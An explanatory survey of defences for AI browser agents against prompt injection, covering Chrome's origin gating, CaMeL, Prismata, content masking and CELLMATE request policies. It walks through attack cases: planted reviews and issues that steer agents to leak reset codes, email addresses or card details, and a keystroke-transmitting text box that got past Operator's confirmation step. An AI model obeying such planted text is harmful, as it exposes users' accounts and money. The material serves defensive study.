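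Companies can use similar lists to limit which websites an agent can use in an employee's everyday browser, without giving it a separate one. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (May 2026) announced a limited preview in which Copilot can navigate pages and fill in forms. According to Microsoft's policy reference, the feature requires Edge 148 or later on Windows or macOS and works only on domains the company has put on an allow list, so Copilot can't browse if the list is empty.

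This default is cautious, but administrators can relax it quickly. Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* describes one switch that permits a ready-made list of sites commonly used for work. Employees are often signed in to such sites, so turning on the switch could give the agent access to much of the data the company wants to protect.

Chrome has three comparable policies, one that controls auto browse in general and two that list allowed and blocked addresses. When Google's *Gemini in Chrome* described them in May 2026, auto browse was not yet available to users of company-managed browsers, so the policies had little to restrict.

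### Booking a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent in a new remote browser to book a trip to a conference. The user types in the city and dates, and the agent compares flights and hotels without signing in anywhere. A planted hotel review might lead the agent to recommend a bad hotel or enter the travel dates into an attacker's form, but it can't make the agent open the user's email, because the browser isn't signed in to that account.

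The user then wants the agent to check for conflicting appointments and signs in to Google Calendar. The same Google session normally opens Gmail, so the agent gains access to the user's email too. It can also press "Sign in with Google" on other websites. After this one login, an agent that follows the instructions in the planted review can reach the user's messages and accounts at other companies.

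Access to mail is useful here because the conference invitation contains the venue and the airline may email a login code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for an earlier product with a virtual browser, warned about a very similar case. A user asks the agent to choose a restaurant after checking their calendar and recent emails. A malicious comment tells the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's website. Although the agent's browser ran on OpenAI's computers, Gmail would still have shown the code because the session was valid.

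To pay, the user signs in to a travel website where their card is saved. If ChatGPT asks for confirmation before the purchase, the user may notice a wrong hotel or price. But signing in also lets the agent see the passport details and past trips in that account, and may let it change other bookings. If the logins persist, the agent still has this access the following week, when the user asks it to compare vacuum cleaners.

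The remote browser still protects the files and programs on the user's laptop, and accounts that an attacker can't open through Google or reset by email. It doesn't protect the mail, calendar and travel accounts, because the user has signed in to them inside that browser.

Keeping the browser logged out doesn't protect accounts that the agent can reach another way. In October 2026, OpenAI added plugins that let ChatGPT search and send iCloud mail and update an iCloud calendar, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026). These plugins don't need a login in the browser. In July, when the cloud browser couldn't sign in to anything, OpenAI suggested using it to track a parcel with details from a connected email account. The agent could therefore read private mail, read untrusted pages and type into public forms, which together meet Willison's three conditions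 for data theft.

The user could give the agent much less access. They could check the calendar themselves, paste in the venue from the invitation, and sign in only to the airline, with a password that doesn't depend on Google. They could enter the card details on the final page and clear the airline's cookies afterwards. If a planted review hijacked the agent during the booking, the agent might still change or cancel the flight, but it would have no session for opening the user's mail.

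## Limiting which websites the agent may read and act on

A separate browser doesn't protect the accounts the user signs in to there, and many tasks need several accounts. The alternative is to let the agent work in the user's everyday browser and have the browser restrict it to certain websites for each task. Google chose this approach for Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the design in December 2025, a month before Google released auto browse. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, warns that an attacker who took over an unrestricted agent would in effect have bypassed site isolation.

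### Agent Origin Sets

Suppose a user asks Gemini in Chrome to order the ingredients for a recipe, leaving out any that their online notes list as already in the kitchen. The agent needs access to a recipe site, a notes service and a grocer's site. The user is also signed in to their mail, bank and work accounts in the same browser.

Gemini's planning model reads the pages and proposes the next step, including which origins to use. It can't add an origin to the task until a gating function has checked that the origin is relevant to what the user asked for. Chrome gives this function no untrusted web content, so a comment planted on the recipe site may mislead the planning model but doesn't reach the gating function.

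For each session, Chrome tracks two sets of approved origins. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. In the example, the recipe site and the notes service can be read-only, but the grocer must be read-writable because the agent fills a shopping cart there. The mail service is in neither set. If a planted comment leads the planner to propose opening the mailbox, the gating function should reject the proposal as irrelevant to buying groceries.

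Chrome can enforce part of this by never sending the model any content from outside the sets, including content in iframes. If the recipe site shows an advertisement in a frame from another company's origin, the user sees it but the model doesn't receive it. The rule doesn't cover an advertisement that the recipe site places directly in its own page, because that text has the recipe site's origin.

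The planner may also use the content of pages the user shares with the agent, but it still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin. For tools that work outside web pages, Chrome separates calls that read data from calls that change something and checks that both suit the task.

### Checks on web addresses

To stop the agent from leaking data in a web address, Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. An address that contains someone's private notes is unlikely to be known already. A conventional program makes this check, so planted text can't override it. The check would probably also have stopped Trail of Bits' leak through invented Wikipedia subdomains.

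When the planner tries to open an origin outside the readable set, a model checks whether the origin is relevant before Chrome starts loading it. Chrome applies the same check if a page itself tries to send the browser to a new origin.

With the address check alone, an attacker could still extract data, but more slowly. The attacker could publish ten ordinary pages, numbered 0 to 9, and wait until Chrome treated them as known. A hijacked agent could then leak a six-digit login code by opening the page for each digit in order, and the attacker's server would record the visits. This attack works only if the gating function approves the attacker's origin, so using both checks gives more protection than using either alone.

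### The User Alignment Critic

Origin sets limit where the agent can act but not what it does there, so a misled agent could still add a gift card to the grocery cart. Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, checks each action after the planner proposes it and vetoes any that doesn't serve the user's stated goal. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan. If the planner fails repeatedly, it can return control to the user.

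The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, without unfiltered web content. Parker acknowledges that the Critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its task is simpler. This separation prevents a page from influencing the Critic directly, but the page can still influence it through the planner, which has read the page and writes the proposal.

How much this matters depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker doesn't specify. If it includes the text the agent is about to type, an attacker might use that text to influence the Critic. If it includes only the action type and field name, the Critic can't tell a normal delivery note from one that contains the user's private notes.

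Parker says the Critic was inspired by the dual-LLM pattern and by CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind. In the dual-LLM pattern, one model uses tools, and only a second model, which can't use them, reads untrusted text. Chrome's design is looser because its planner both reads pages and proposes actions, and only the models that check it are isolated. This allows the agent to respond to whatever it finds on a page, but safety then depends on the checks catching a bad proposal.

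Chrome also scans each page for prompt injections while the planner runs, and it asks the user to confirm some actions. Google tests these layers together against automatically generated hostile websites and uses the attack success rate to judge engineering changes. Parker's post doesn't report any of these rates, so it doesn't show how often the gating function or the Critic makes a mistake. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the boundaries.

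### Counting the routes between websites

Origin sets could reduce an agent's reach by limiting the number of routes data can take from one origin to another. As an illustration that doesn't come from Google, if an agent may read r origins and act on w of them, each writable origin can receive data from every other readable origin. That makes w × (r − 1) directed routes.

| Arrangement | Readable origins | Writable origins | Directed routes |
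|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted agent, 40 logged-in origins | 40 | 40 | 40 × 39 = 1,560 |
| Recipe task, all three origins writable | 3 | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Recipe task, only the grocer writable | 3 | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

In the last row, data can move from the recipe site and the notes service to the grocer. The agent can't change the notes or post them as a comment on the recipe site.

The count leaves out websites where the user isn't signed in, such as the attacker's own. An unrestricted agent could carry data from any of the 40 accounts to such a site, which adds 40 routes. The number of routes is also a poor measure of harm, since one route from a mailbox to a public forum could be worse than hundreds of routes between shops.

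### What Chrome's source code shows

According to Parker, Google's first version simplified the full design by tracking only the read-writable set. In the recipe task, the notes service would then presumably have to be in that set too, leaving six routes instead of two. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected real tasks, since overly strict checks would interrupt users unnecessarily.

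The code that controls the agent's navigation, in Chromium (2025), shows how the browser handles a new page. As of June 2026, it made these checks in order:

1. If company policy explicitly allows or blocks the address, Chrome follows the policy and skips the remaining checks.
2. Chrome consults its own safety list, which can allow or block a move from one address to another.
3. If neither list decides the matter and the new page has the same origin as the current one, Chrome opens it.
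4. For any other origin, Chrome checks a list of sensitive sites, unless the user has already confirmed that origin. It asks the user before opening a sensitive site.
5. If the site isn't sensitive and the agent has already used the origin, or a server has instructed it to use the origin, Chrome opens the page.
6. If the origin is still new, Chrome can ask a server or the user to approve it.

The last check, confirmation of new origins, is the closest to Parker's relevance test. Chromium's settings file turned navigation gating on by default but left this check off, so a new origin that was neither blocked nor sensitive would open without a relevance check at this point. Another setting, on by default, allowed the agent's tool requests to add new origins implicitly. Comments in Chromium also describe a "dark launch" mode, in which Chrome would query the server about each new origin but only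 log the answer. This would let Google measure how many tasks the check would interrupt before enforcing it.

The version of Chrome people were using may have had a relevance check despite these defaults, because Google can change such settings through field trials without changing the published code. A server may also check relevance before it sends the browser an action. The action data in Chromium can include newly approved writable origins, which the browser adds to its record for the task. The action data has no corresponding field for read-only origins, which fits Parker's account of the first version.

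In June, Google also didn't seem to have fully put the frame rule into practice yet. Chromium had code to hide frames from other websites in the agent's screenshots, but it worked only with a screenshot method that was off by default. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found in early 2026 that Gemini could read frames from other origins, although their tests may not have covered every mode of the agent.

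By August 2026, the agent's main folder in Chromium no longer contained the settings file or the origin checker. A newer file in Chromium (2026) uses a shared module for origin gating, so the engineers may have moved the checks there. The June defaults may be out of date.

That newer file also includes a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A developer who controls Chrome through its debugging tools can start it with a list of allowed addresses, a list of blocked addresses, or both. If there is an allow list, Chrome blocks every address that isn't on it, which suits a job whose websites the developer knows in advance. If the list's format is invalid, the code logs an error and applies no rules at all.

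### What a misled agent can still do

Chrome uses a model to judge relevance, and isolating that model from web pages makes some decisions harder. In the parcel example, the shop's order page links to a courier that the user may never have heard of. The gating function has to judge the courier's site from the user's request and the site's web address, because it can't read the order page to learn that this courier has the parcel. An attacker could register a web address that sounds like a courier's and plant a link to it on the shop's page. Accepting unfamiliar couriers may let in the attacker's site, but rejecting them stops the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks.

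Vague requests make it even harder to judge which websites are relevant. If the user asks the agent to deal with today's email, almost any website could be relevant. The user's bank might be relevant because one message mentions a late payment, but an attacker can send such a message too.

Origin sets also don't specify which data may go to which writable origin. Once the agent has read the notes in the recipe task, the sets don't distinguish between putting flour in the grocer's cart and pasting the notes into a public product review. The Critic might veto the review, but that again depends on a model. The sets don't help either if the planted text, the private data and a way to send that data out are all on one allowed website, as in Trail of Bits' attack through Instagram messages.

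### Stricter separation between origins

Trail of Bits has proposed a rule that requires no judgement about relevance. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat, counting each attached file as a separate origin. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only there. If it contains two or more, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

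The rule would block the thefts between websites described earlier. An agent that had read a hostile page could contact only that page's origin, so it couldn't fetch anything from the user's mailbox. But the rule would also prevent the recipe task, because the agent couldn't open the grocer's site after reading the recipe. Tracking a parcel from a shop's site to a courier's would fail for the same reason. Trail of Bits would treat a web search as content from several origins and allow it only in an empty chat. The agent could then summarise the search results but couldn't open any of them.

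Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research. Its shorter-term suggestions include replacing broad browsing tools with a separate tool for each service, such as one for Gmail. Each tool could do less harm if an attacker misused it, but developers might need dozens of them, and the agent would have trouble with uncommon websites.

Another design would run a separate agent for each origin. In the recipe task, one agent would read the recipe, another would read the notes and a third would fill the cart. A coordinator would know the user's request and pass information between the agents, but it wouldn't read any pages. A planted comment could hijack the recipe agent, but that agent would have no access to the notes or the grocer.

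The protection would depend on what the agents could pass to each other. If the recipe agent could send free text, it could forward the planted instructions to the grocer's agent. If the coordinator accepted only a list of food names and quantities, the attacker might still add ten jars of saffron to the order, but couldn't send the grocer's agent a new task. A fixed format like this is easy to design for ingredients but much harder for an open-ended request, such as planning a holiday, where nobody knows beforehand what information the agents will need to exchange.

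### Labels that follow data

Information-flow control addresses the problem of data going to any writable origin. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may receive it, and carries the label along when it combines or copies the data. If a value contains data from two sources, its label lists both. Only recipients permitted for both may receive it. For two pieces of data a and b:

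- sources(a and b) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)
- recipients(a and b) = recipients(a) ∩ recipients(b)

Suppose anyone may receive the recipe, but only the user and the grocer may receive the notes. The shopping list depends on both, so only the user and the grocer may receive it. The system would let the agent put the items in the grocer's cart, but would block it from posting the list in a public product review, which anyone could read. Under origin sets, both actions would count as writing to the same permitted origin.

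CaMeL builds this idea into an agent. One model receives the user's request, without any untrusted content, and writes a short program for the task. Another model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted content and only fills in values the program needs, such as a list of ingredients. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks them against a security policy before each tool call. Planted text can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program.

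Fides, a design from Microsoft, also labels data by confidentiality and by integrity, meaning whether an untrusted party could have influenced it. Its planner can choose new actions as the task proceeds, but once it has read untrusted text, the policy can block actions with serious consequences. To avoid exposing the planner unnecessarily, Fides can store text in a variable that the planner passes to a tool without reading the text.

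Both designs work best when the agent uses well-defined tools. A tool for sending email has separate fields for the recipient and the message, so a program can check the label on each. A browser agent's action is often just a click at a point on the screen. The click might open a menu or submit a payment, and the system must determine which before it can apply a policy. A screenshot may also combine content from several origins. If the system applies every origin's label to the whole image, it may block harmless actions.

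Researchers have tried to extend CaMeL to computer-use agents, which operate programs through the screen. The planner writes the whole plan before any untrusted content appears on the screen, including branches for situations the agent might encounter. Another model then chooses the branch that matches the screen. Planted text still can't add steps, but a deceptive page can steer the agent into the wrong branch or make a harmful button look like the one in the plan. Planning ahead also works poorly on unfamiliar websites, where the planner can't predict what choices the pages will offer.

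### Proposals at W3C

According to W3C's minutes of the November 2025 session, one participant proposed an "outer envelope" of fixed rules for which sites an agent may act on for a given request, and where it may paste data or fill in passwords and card numbers. Agent Origin Sets, which Google announced a month later, are an outer envelope of this kind. An "inner envelope" would govern the remaining actions. The participant thought the model's own defences might be enough for many of those, but preferred to find conventional controls there too.

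The participant who objected that an agent could still overpay within such limits also noted that people resist different sales tactics because they have different biases and defences. An agent behaves much the same for everyone, so a shop that finds one way to manipulate it can use that on all the agent's users.

Another proposal was to track where an agent's information comes from, so that a website could refuse information the agent had picked up on Reddit, for example. Johann Hofmann, one of the session's chairs, suggested also trying the reverse, a rule that keeps an agent's information from reaching a particular site. The proposals resemble the integrity and confidentiality labels in Fides, with websites helping to set the rules.

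Some participants doubted that websites would set such rules honestly. A publisher that dislikes AI agents might mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Even an honest rule about advertisements could be too simple. A user planning a trip might want the agent to notice an advertisement for a discounted flight but ignore one with a fake virus warning. Chrome's frame rule would hide both if they came from unrelated origins. One participant pointed out that users may become frustrated when they can see something that the agent can't.

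The participants also disagreed about whether websites should mark sensitive content for agents to avoid. One argued that such marks help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one sensitive item and can find it without the marks. Another replied that a browser can't tell an honest mark from a malicious one. A shop could mark its real price as unsafe, so that the agent avoids it and clicks a button that buys the same product at a higher price.

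## Limiting what the agent sees and clicks within a page

Suppose Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie from an online shop. The agent has to read the product reviews, and Eve, an attacker, has used one to instruct it to post Alice's card details as a reply. Origin sets don't help, because the whole attack takes place on a website the agent needs. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can exploit agents through comments, reviews and advertisements they encounter during ordinary tasks.

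A narrower limit would let the agent use the order button but not the reply form. But a defence can't tell from a click alone what the click will do, which is also why CaMeL is hard to apply to browser agents. The defence has to read the page to find out, and the page also contains the attacker's text. If a model does the reading, the attacker can try to mislead that model too. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls this the web entanglement problem.

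### How Prismata sets permissions

Prismata, a design from UC Berkeley, works between the browser and the agent. It examines each page's DOM and gives the agent a restricted copy. Website developers don't have to do anything.

In the DOM tree, an order button might be inside an order box, inside the product section, inside the body of the page. Villa and Tan call this chain the element's critical path. For each button, link and field, Prismata's action gate gives a language model the critical path, the element's own text and the user's task, and the model decides whether the task needs that element. Eve's review is on a different branch of the tree from the order button, so the model's input for the button is the same whether or not the review exists.

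Some controls have a stranger's text on their critical path. For example, a button for sending direct messages may be inside a profile box that also contains a name someone chose. Prismata therefore makes a second pass based on the Biba integrity model, a 1977 set of rules for secure computer systems. Under these rules, a program may not read data less trusted than itself or change data more trusted than itself.

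In this pass, a model labels elements according to who wrote them: the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an external party such as an advertiser. It works down from the top of the tree. When it labels an element, it sees only that element and the ones above it. Prismata then locks the label, and nothing inside the element can receive a more trusted one.

Developers often give a review section a heading such as "Reviews" or an internal name such as "review-card". When the model reaches one of these cues, it can label the section and everything in it as user content before it sees any of the reviews. If an attacker wrote a review that looked like an official notice from the shop, it would still be labeled as user content.

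Another model, which sees the task but nothing from the page, decides which kinds of content the task requires. Prismata removes user, seller and advertiser content that the task doesn't require and makes the rest read-only. An element's final permission is the lower of the two results:

permission(element) = min(action gate, second pass)

A conventional program enforces the result. It deletes the elements marked for removal from the agent's copy of the page and takes away the identifiers the agent would need to click read-only ones. If the agent tries to use a forbidden element anyway, the program rejects the action. Prismata repeats the process after every action, because the page may have changed.

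For Alice's task, it should treat the shop's page roughly like this:

| Part of the page | Action gate | Second pass | Agent's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order button | Needed | Developer content | Read and click |
| Account settings button | Not needed | Developer content | No clicking |
| Text of the reviews | Not a control | User content, needed | Read only |
| Reply button under a review | Not needed | Inside user content | No clicking |
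| Banner advertisement | Not needed | External content, not needed | None (removed) |

The agent still reads Eve's review and may be misled by it, but it can't post the reply. If the review contained an instruction to reset Alice's password, the agent couldn't do that either, because the task doesn't require access to her account settings.

### Where planted text can still influence the permissions

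Usually, the attacker's text isn't on the critical path of the control the attacker wants the agent to use, so the action gate decides without seeing it. If the text is on the path but comes after a cue such as a "Reviews" heading, it may mislead the action gate, but the second pass has already restricted that part of the page. Because Prismata uses the lower of the two permissions, the attacker has to defeat both the action gate and the second pass.

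The remaining case is text on the path with no cue before it. Suppose a site puts a username in an unlabelled box that also contains a payment button. Both models might read the username before deciding about the button, so an attacker could choose a username that misleads them. Even then, the attacker could affect only the controls inside that box.

Villa and Tan examined 5,664 pages from more than 1,500 popular websites to find out how common this arrangement is. Half came from a public web archive and half from recorded browsing tasks. The pages contained 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, of which 1,086, or 1.2 percent, were on the path to a control. Only 94 of those, about 0.1 percent of the total, had no cue before them.

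Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links. The researchers consider these low-risk because opening a page on a well-built site shouldn't change anything, although the emailed login links that some services use are an exception. Excluding ordinary links leaves 15 cases, or 0.017 percent.

The language models that annotated the pages in this survey may have missed some of the same untrusted content that Prismata would miss. The percentages don't measure the chance that an attack will succeed, because an attacker can look for a site with the exposed arrangement and target its users.

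### Tests of Prismata

Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena, a benchmark that includes a shop, a forum and a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The agent used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. The attacks were pop-ups that resembled advertisements. One offered a shortcut, one claimed the task was already complete, and one told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content, for example by clicking the pop-up.

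| Attack | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

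When there was no attack, Prismata reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by about a ninth. Under attack, the agent completed five times as many tasks with Prismata as without it.

These pop-ups were probably easier to stop than Eve's review would be. Most tasks don't need advertisements, so Prismata can remove a pop-up before the agent sees it. But Alice's agent has to read the reviews, so its protection depends on Prismata disabling the right buttons. In a test closer to this situation, an attack tried to make the agent change the user's email address through the site's own account page. The attack succeeded at most once in 21 attempts even without Prismata, so its failure with Prismata is only weak evidence that Prismata stops such attacks.

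The researchers also ran adaptive attacks, designed to get around the defence, on 20 tasks. The three types of attack succeeded in 65 to 100 percent of cases without Prismata and never with it. But even if the true success rate were 14 percent, 20 attacks in a row would fail about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The paper gives few details about how the attacks adapted.

To check the labels, an expert spent about 20 hours labelling 20 pages by hand. The expert agreed with 98.7 percent of GPT-5.4 nano's decisions to leave an element available to the agent. But the model also blocked many elements the expert allowed, leaving only 82.7 percent of them available. Its mistakes therefore mostly made the agent less useful, although a single wrongly allowed button could be enough for an attack.

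Prismata also makes the agent slower and more expensive. In matched runs of 20 tasks, model requests took about 1,650 seconds in total without Prismata and 4,130 seconds with it. Some requests run at the same time, so the user would wait less than these totals. The cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even with the savings from reusing labels on pages with similar structures.

The agent completed fewer than a third of the tasks even when nobody attacked it. A more capable agent would get further into long tasks and use more of a site's controls, so the tests don't show how often Prismata would interfere with such an agent.

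### Attacks and tasks Prismata doesn't cover

Prismata handles only text. An agent that also uses screenshots could still receive planted text or a manipulated image through them, although Villa and Tan think the same permissions could be applied to images.

Prismata also can't prevent misuse of permissions the task needs. Eve could write glowing reviews of her own overpriced bow tie, and the agent might order it. Villa and Tan consider fake reviews a moderation problem for the shop. Similarly, Prismata checks which form field the agent uses but not what it types there. If the order form has a box for a message to the seller, a misled agent might put private information in it.

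Some tasks, such as replying to a comment, require the agent to act inside content that other people wrote. Making that content read-only would prevent these tasks. The researchers suggest giving such tasks to a separate, isolated agent, but they haven't built one.

### Hiding reviews behind placeholders

Another design keeps the agent from reading the reviews at all. It replaces each piece of untrusted content with a numbered placeholder (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*). Alice's agent would see the shop's menus and buttons, with placeholders in place of the reviews.

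The agent gets information about a review by querying a second, isolated model, as in the dual-LLM pattern. This model can return only yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a list the agent provides. Eve's review might cause a wrong answer, but it can't pass an instruction to the agent. The second model also processes each review separately, so Eve's review can't affect the answers about the others.

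In tests on GitLab, attacks succeeded 17 percent of the time against an undefended agent and never against an agent with masking. Masking raised the cost of a typical task by 5 to 84 percent, depending on the agent's model and the type of task. Some tasks failed because they needed free text, such as a contributor's email address. For these, the researchers let the second model return text if the user approved it first.

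The protection depends on labelling every untrusted element correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled one element as trusted, 6 percent of attacks succeeded, close to the 8 percent for a defence that relied on a warning in the prompt. Website owners could provide the labels, and the researchers covered GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit with only 15 to 30 handwritten rules per site. They also had a model infer labels from pages with the text stripped out. The model caught all the untrusted content on Reddit but left some visible on Booking.com and GitLab.

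Even with perfect labels, a wrong answer can have serious consequences. In one example, the user asks the agent to invite someone to a particular code repository. The agent can't see the repository names, so it queries the second model about each one until the answer is yes. An attacker could give a repository a name that misleads the second model, and the agent would then invite the person to the wrong repository.

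### Showing the model one element at a time

Labels based on a page's structure can also miss content from other companies. When a script from an outside review service adds reviews to a shop's page, for example, the browser treats them as the shop's own content. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) examined 1,270 real home pages and found that browsers' standard attribution missed 58.7 percent of third-party elements. Iqbal's design, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element, so it doesn't need a model to guess where an element came from.

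INTACT also shows the model only one element at a time when the model is deciding what to do. The model receives the user's request and a list of the steps so far, but no text from other elements. It can act only on the element it is shown, so text in a review can't make it click a button elsewhere on the page. If the element belongs to a third party, INTACT asks the user before acting on it.

In tests on 1,091 pages, Iqbal instructed the model to obey any planted text. A conventional agent planned to follow the attack on 73.1 percent of the pages. With INTACT, 12.8 percent of attacks got through the planning stage, and each could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Most of these attacks directed the model to the attacker's own button or text field, which it could use without seeing anything else on the page.

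But INTACT trusts content from the shop's own server, so if the shop stores Eve's review itself, INTACT treats the review as the shop's content. The review still can't direct the agent to another element, but if it contained a link, the agent could presumably click that link without asking Alice.

Isolation also makes some tasks impossible. The model can't compare elements, so it can't, for example, find the bow tie with the best reviews. Planning a task took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional agent. Iqbal estimates that running requests in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds. In 3.7 percent of tasks, a model used to judge the plans rated only the conventional agent's plan as suitable, but its results were inconclusive for about a third of each agent's plans.

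### Permissions from users and websites

Users could also grant permissions for parts of a page directly. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which an application specifies what data or function each page element represents. A calendar might organise its events by year, month and day. The user could then let an agent read the events for October 15 but not change them, and the system would black out the rest of the calendar. This limit doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but the application has to describe its pages correctly and the user has to choose suitable permissions.

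*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which website owners can list elements that agents must not click, or actions that need a person's confirmation. A shop could use it to stop agents from clicking the reply button. Like agent sitemaps, which describe a site's network requests, these files require work from each website. They restrict only agents whose developers choose to follow them. If a developer relies on the model to follow the file, planted text might cause the model to ignore it, so a conventional program would have to enforce the rules.

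## Limiting the requests the agent's browser may send

Prismata controls which parts of a page an agent may click. A browser could instead check the requests it is about to send, since clicking an order button has no effect until the browser sends the order to the shop's server. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), from UC San Diego, describes such a design.

### Why rules about clicks fail

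Meng and colleagues analyse an attack on OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent. A user asks Operator to investigate an issue, or problem report, in a public project on GitHub. Strangers can open issues on most GitHub projects, and an attacker has planted instructions in this issue. Operator follows the instructions and opens Hacker News, a discussion site where the user is signed in. It reads the user's private email address there and sends it to a website the attacker controls.

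Operator usually asked the user before it submitted a form. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator*, explains that Johann Rehberger, who found the attack, got around this with a text box that sends its contents to the server as the agent types. This leaked the address without a form submission, so a rule about submitting forms didn't cover it. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* that a submit button triggered the safeguards more often.

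Barring an agent from navigating directly to a site does not reliably keep it away, because an agent can reach most pages by many routes and nobody can list them all. In a preliminary experiment with browser-use, an open-source agent framework, Meng and colleagues stopped the agent from opening Hacker News directly, so it searched on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Blocking DuckDuckGo too would have closed only one of the other routes.

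Rules about individual clicks are even harder to write, because a program first has to work out what each click would do. Security researchers call this mismatch between low-level actions and their meaning the semantic gap. Even after the program approves a click, the page can change before the browser performs it, so the click lands on a different button.

### The agent sitemap

Browsers communicate with websites mostly through HTTP requests. Each request has an address and a method, such as GET, which normally fetches data, or POST, which normally submits data. On GitLab, for example, a POST request to the address ending in `/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key, which can give its holder access to the user's code. The request does the same thing whichever button the agent pressed to send it.

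An outside program can't always tell what a request means from its address. CELLMATE therefore uses an agent sitemap, which the website's developers publish. Each entry describes a type of request and gives the corresponding action a name and a short explanation. The developers, or a third party the user trusts, also write ready-made policies for these actions. Part of the researchers' example for Amazon looks like this:

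| Request | Action | Policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET, cart page | ViewCart | View the shopping cart | Allow |
| POST, cart address | UpdateCart | Update the shopping cart | Allow |
| POST, order address | PlaceOrder | Purchase up to a set amount | Allow on a condition |

A policy can also deny an action outright. An employer could use this to stop agents from deleting projects on the company's GitLab site, without having to know which requests delete a project.

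For each task, CELLMATE is supposed to activate the narrowest policies that are sufficient. Policy A is narrower than policy B if it allows only some of B's actions:

actions(A) ⊂ actions(B)

A policy for reading issues is narrower than one for reading and writing them. But if a site offered only "read and comment" and "read and upvote" policies, neither would be narrower than the other, so a task that required only reading would have no clear best choice. Developers have to design a site's policies to avoid such cases.

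Meng and colleagues manually wrote a sitemap covering 51 GitLab functions. They started from a list in GitLab's code that connects each request to the function that handles it. They compare the work to writing documentation for programmers. Someone would also have to update the sitemap whenever a change to the site affected these requests.

### Choosing policies from the task

Most users can't be expected to choose these policies themselves, so CELLMATE has a language model choose them in two steps. The model first receives only the user's task and lists the websites that the task names. If the task is to read a shopping list in Gmail and add the items to an Amazon cart, the model should list both sites. Then, for each site, the model receives the task and the available policies, selects the smallest set that is sufficient for the task, and fills in any amounts.

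The model does this before the agent starts work and, like Chrome's gating function, receives no text from web pages. CELLMATE then shows the user the selected policies, with their descriptions and amounts. The user can correct mistakes before confirming, but this helps only if they read the list carefully. After the user confirms, the permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

In the Operator case, the task mentions only GitHub. CELLMATE would block requests to Hacker News whether the agent typed the address, followed a link or used a search engine. It would also block requests to the attacker's server, including those from a text box that transmits every keystroke.

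A website often needs other servers to work properly. Amazon, for instance, keeps product pictures on a separate domain. Developers can therefore add a list of trusted domains that the browser may contact during the task.

### A $50 purchase limit

Suppose a user asks an agent to view their Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50. The model selects the policy for viewing the cart and the policy for limited purchases, and sets the maximum to 50. CELLMATE, which runs as a Chrome extension, enforces the limit as follows:

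1. While the checkout page is open, the extension reads the total from the page and stores it. It has to do this early because the page is gone by the time the browser sends the order.
2. The agent presses the order button, and the extension intercepts the resulting request.
3. The extension looks up the request in a table built from the sitemap and finds that it means PlaceOrder.
4. A short program compares the stored total with the maximum. If the total is 50 or less, the extension lets the request through. Otherwise, it blocks it.

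The ready-made policy would allow an order for exactly $50, but the user asked for less than that. The user could correct this by changing the maximum to $49.99 in the confirmation dialog.

A hijacked agent could also get around the limit by placing two $49 orders, which would each pass the check but cost the user $98 in total. CELLMATE has an optional counter to prevent this. The user or an administrator sets how many orders the agent may place, and the extension keeps count in the browser's storage. If the agent may place only one order, the extension blocks the second. In general, an agent allowed n orders of up to L dollars each can spend at most n × L dollars.

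The total must also be up to date. If the agent doubles the quantity of a $30 item and orders immediately, the page may still show $30 when the real total is $60. Amazon avoids this by disabling its checkout button until the new total appears. For sites without such a safeguard, the researchers added a program between the agent and the browser that slows rapid changes.

### Tests of CELLMATE

Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-sharing sites. Two researchers labelled each task with the smallest set of policies it needed. The table shows how often each model chose exactly that set. The last row combines the three types of site.

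| Type of website | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 149 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Travel | 36 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Code sharing | 24 | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| All | 209 | 96.2% | 97.6% | 99.0% |

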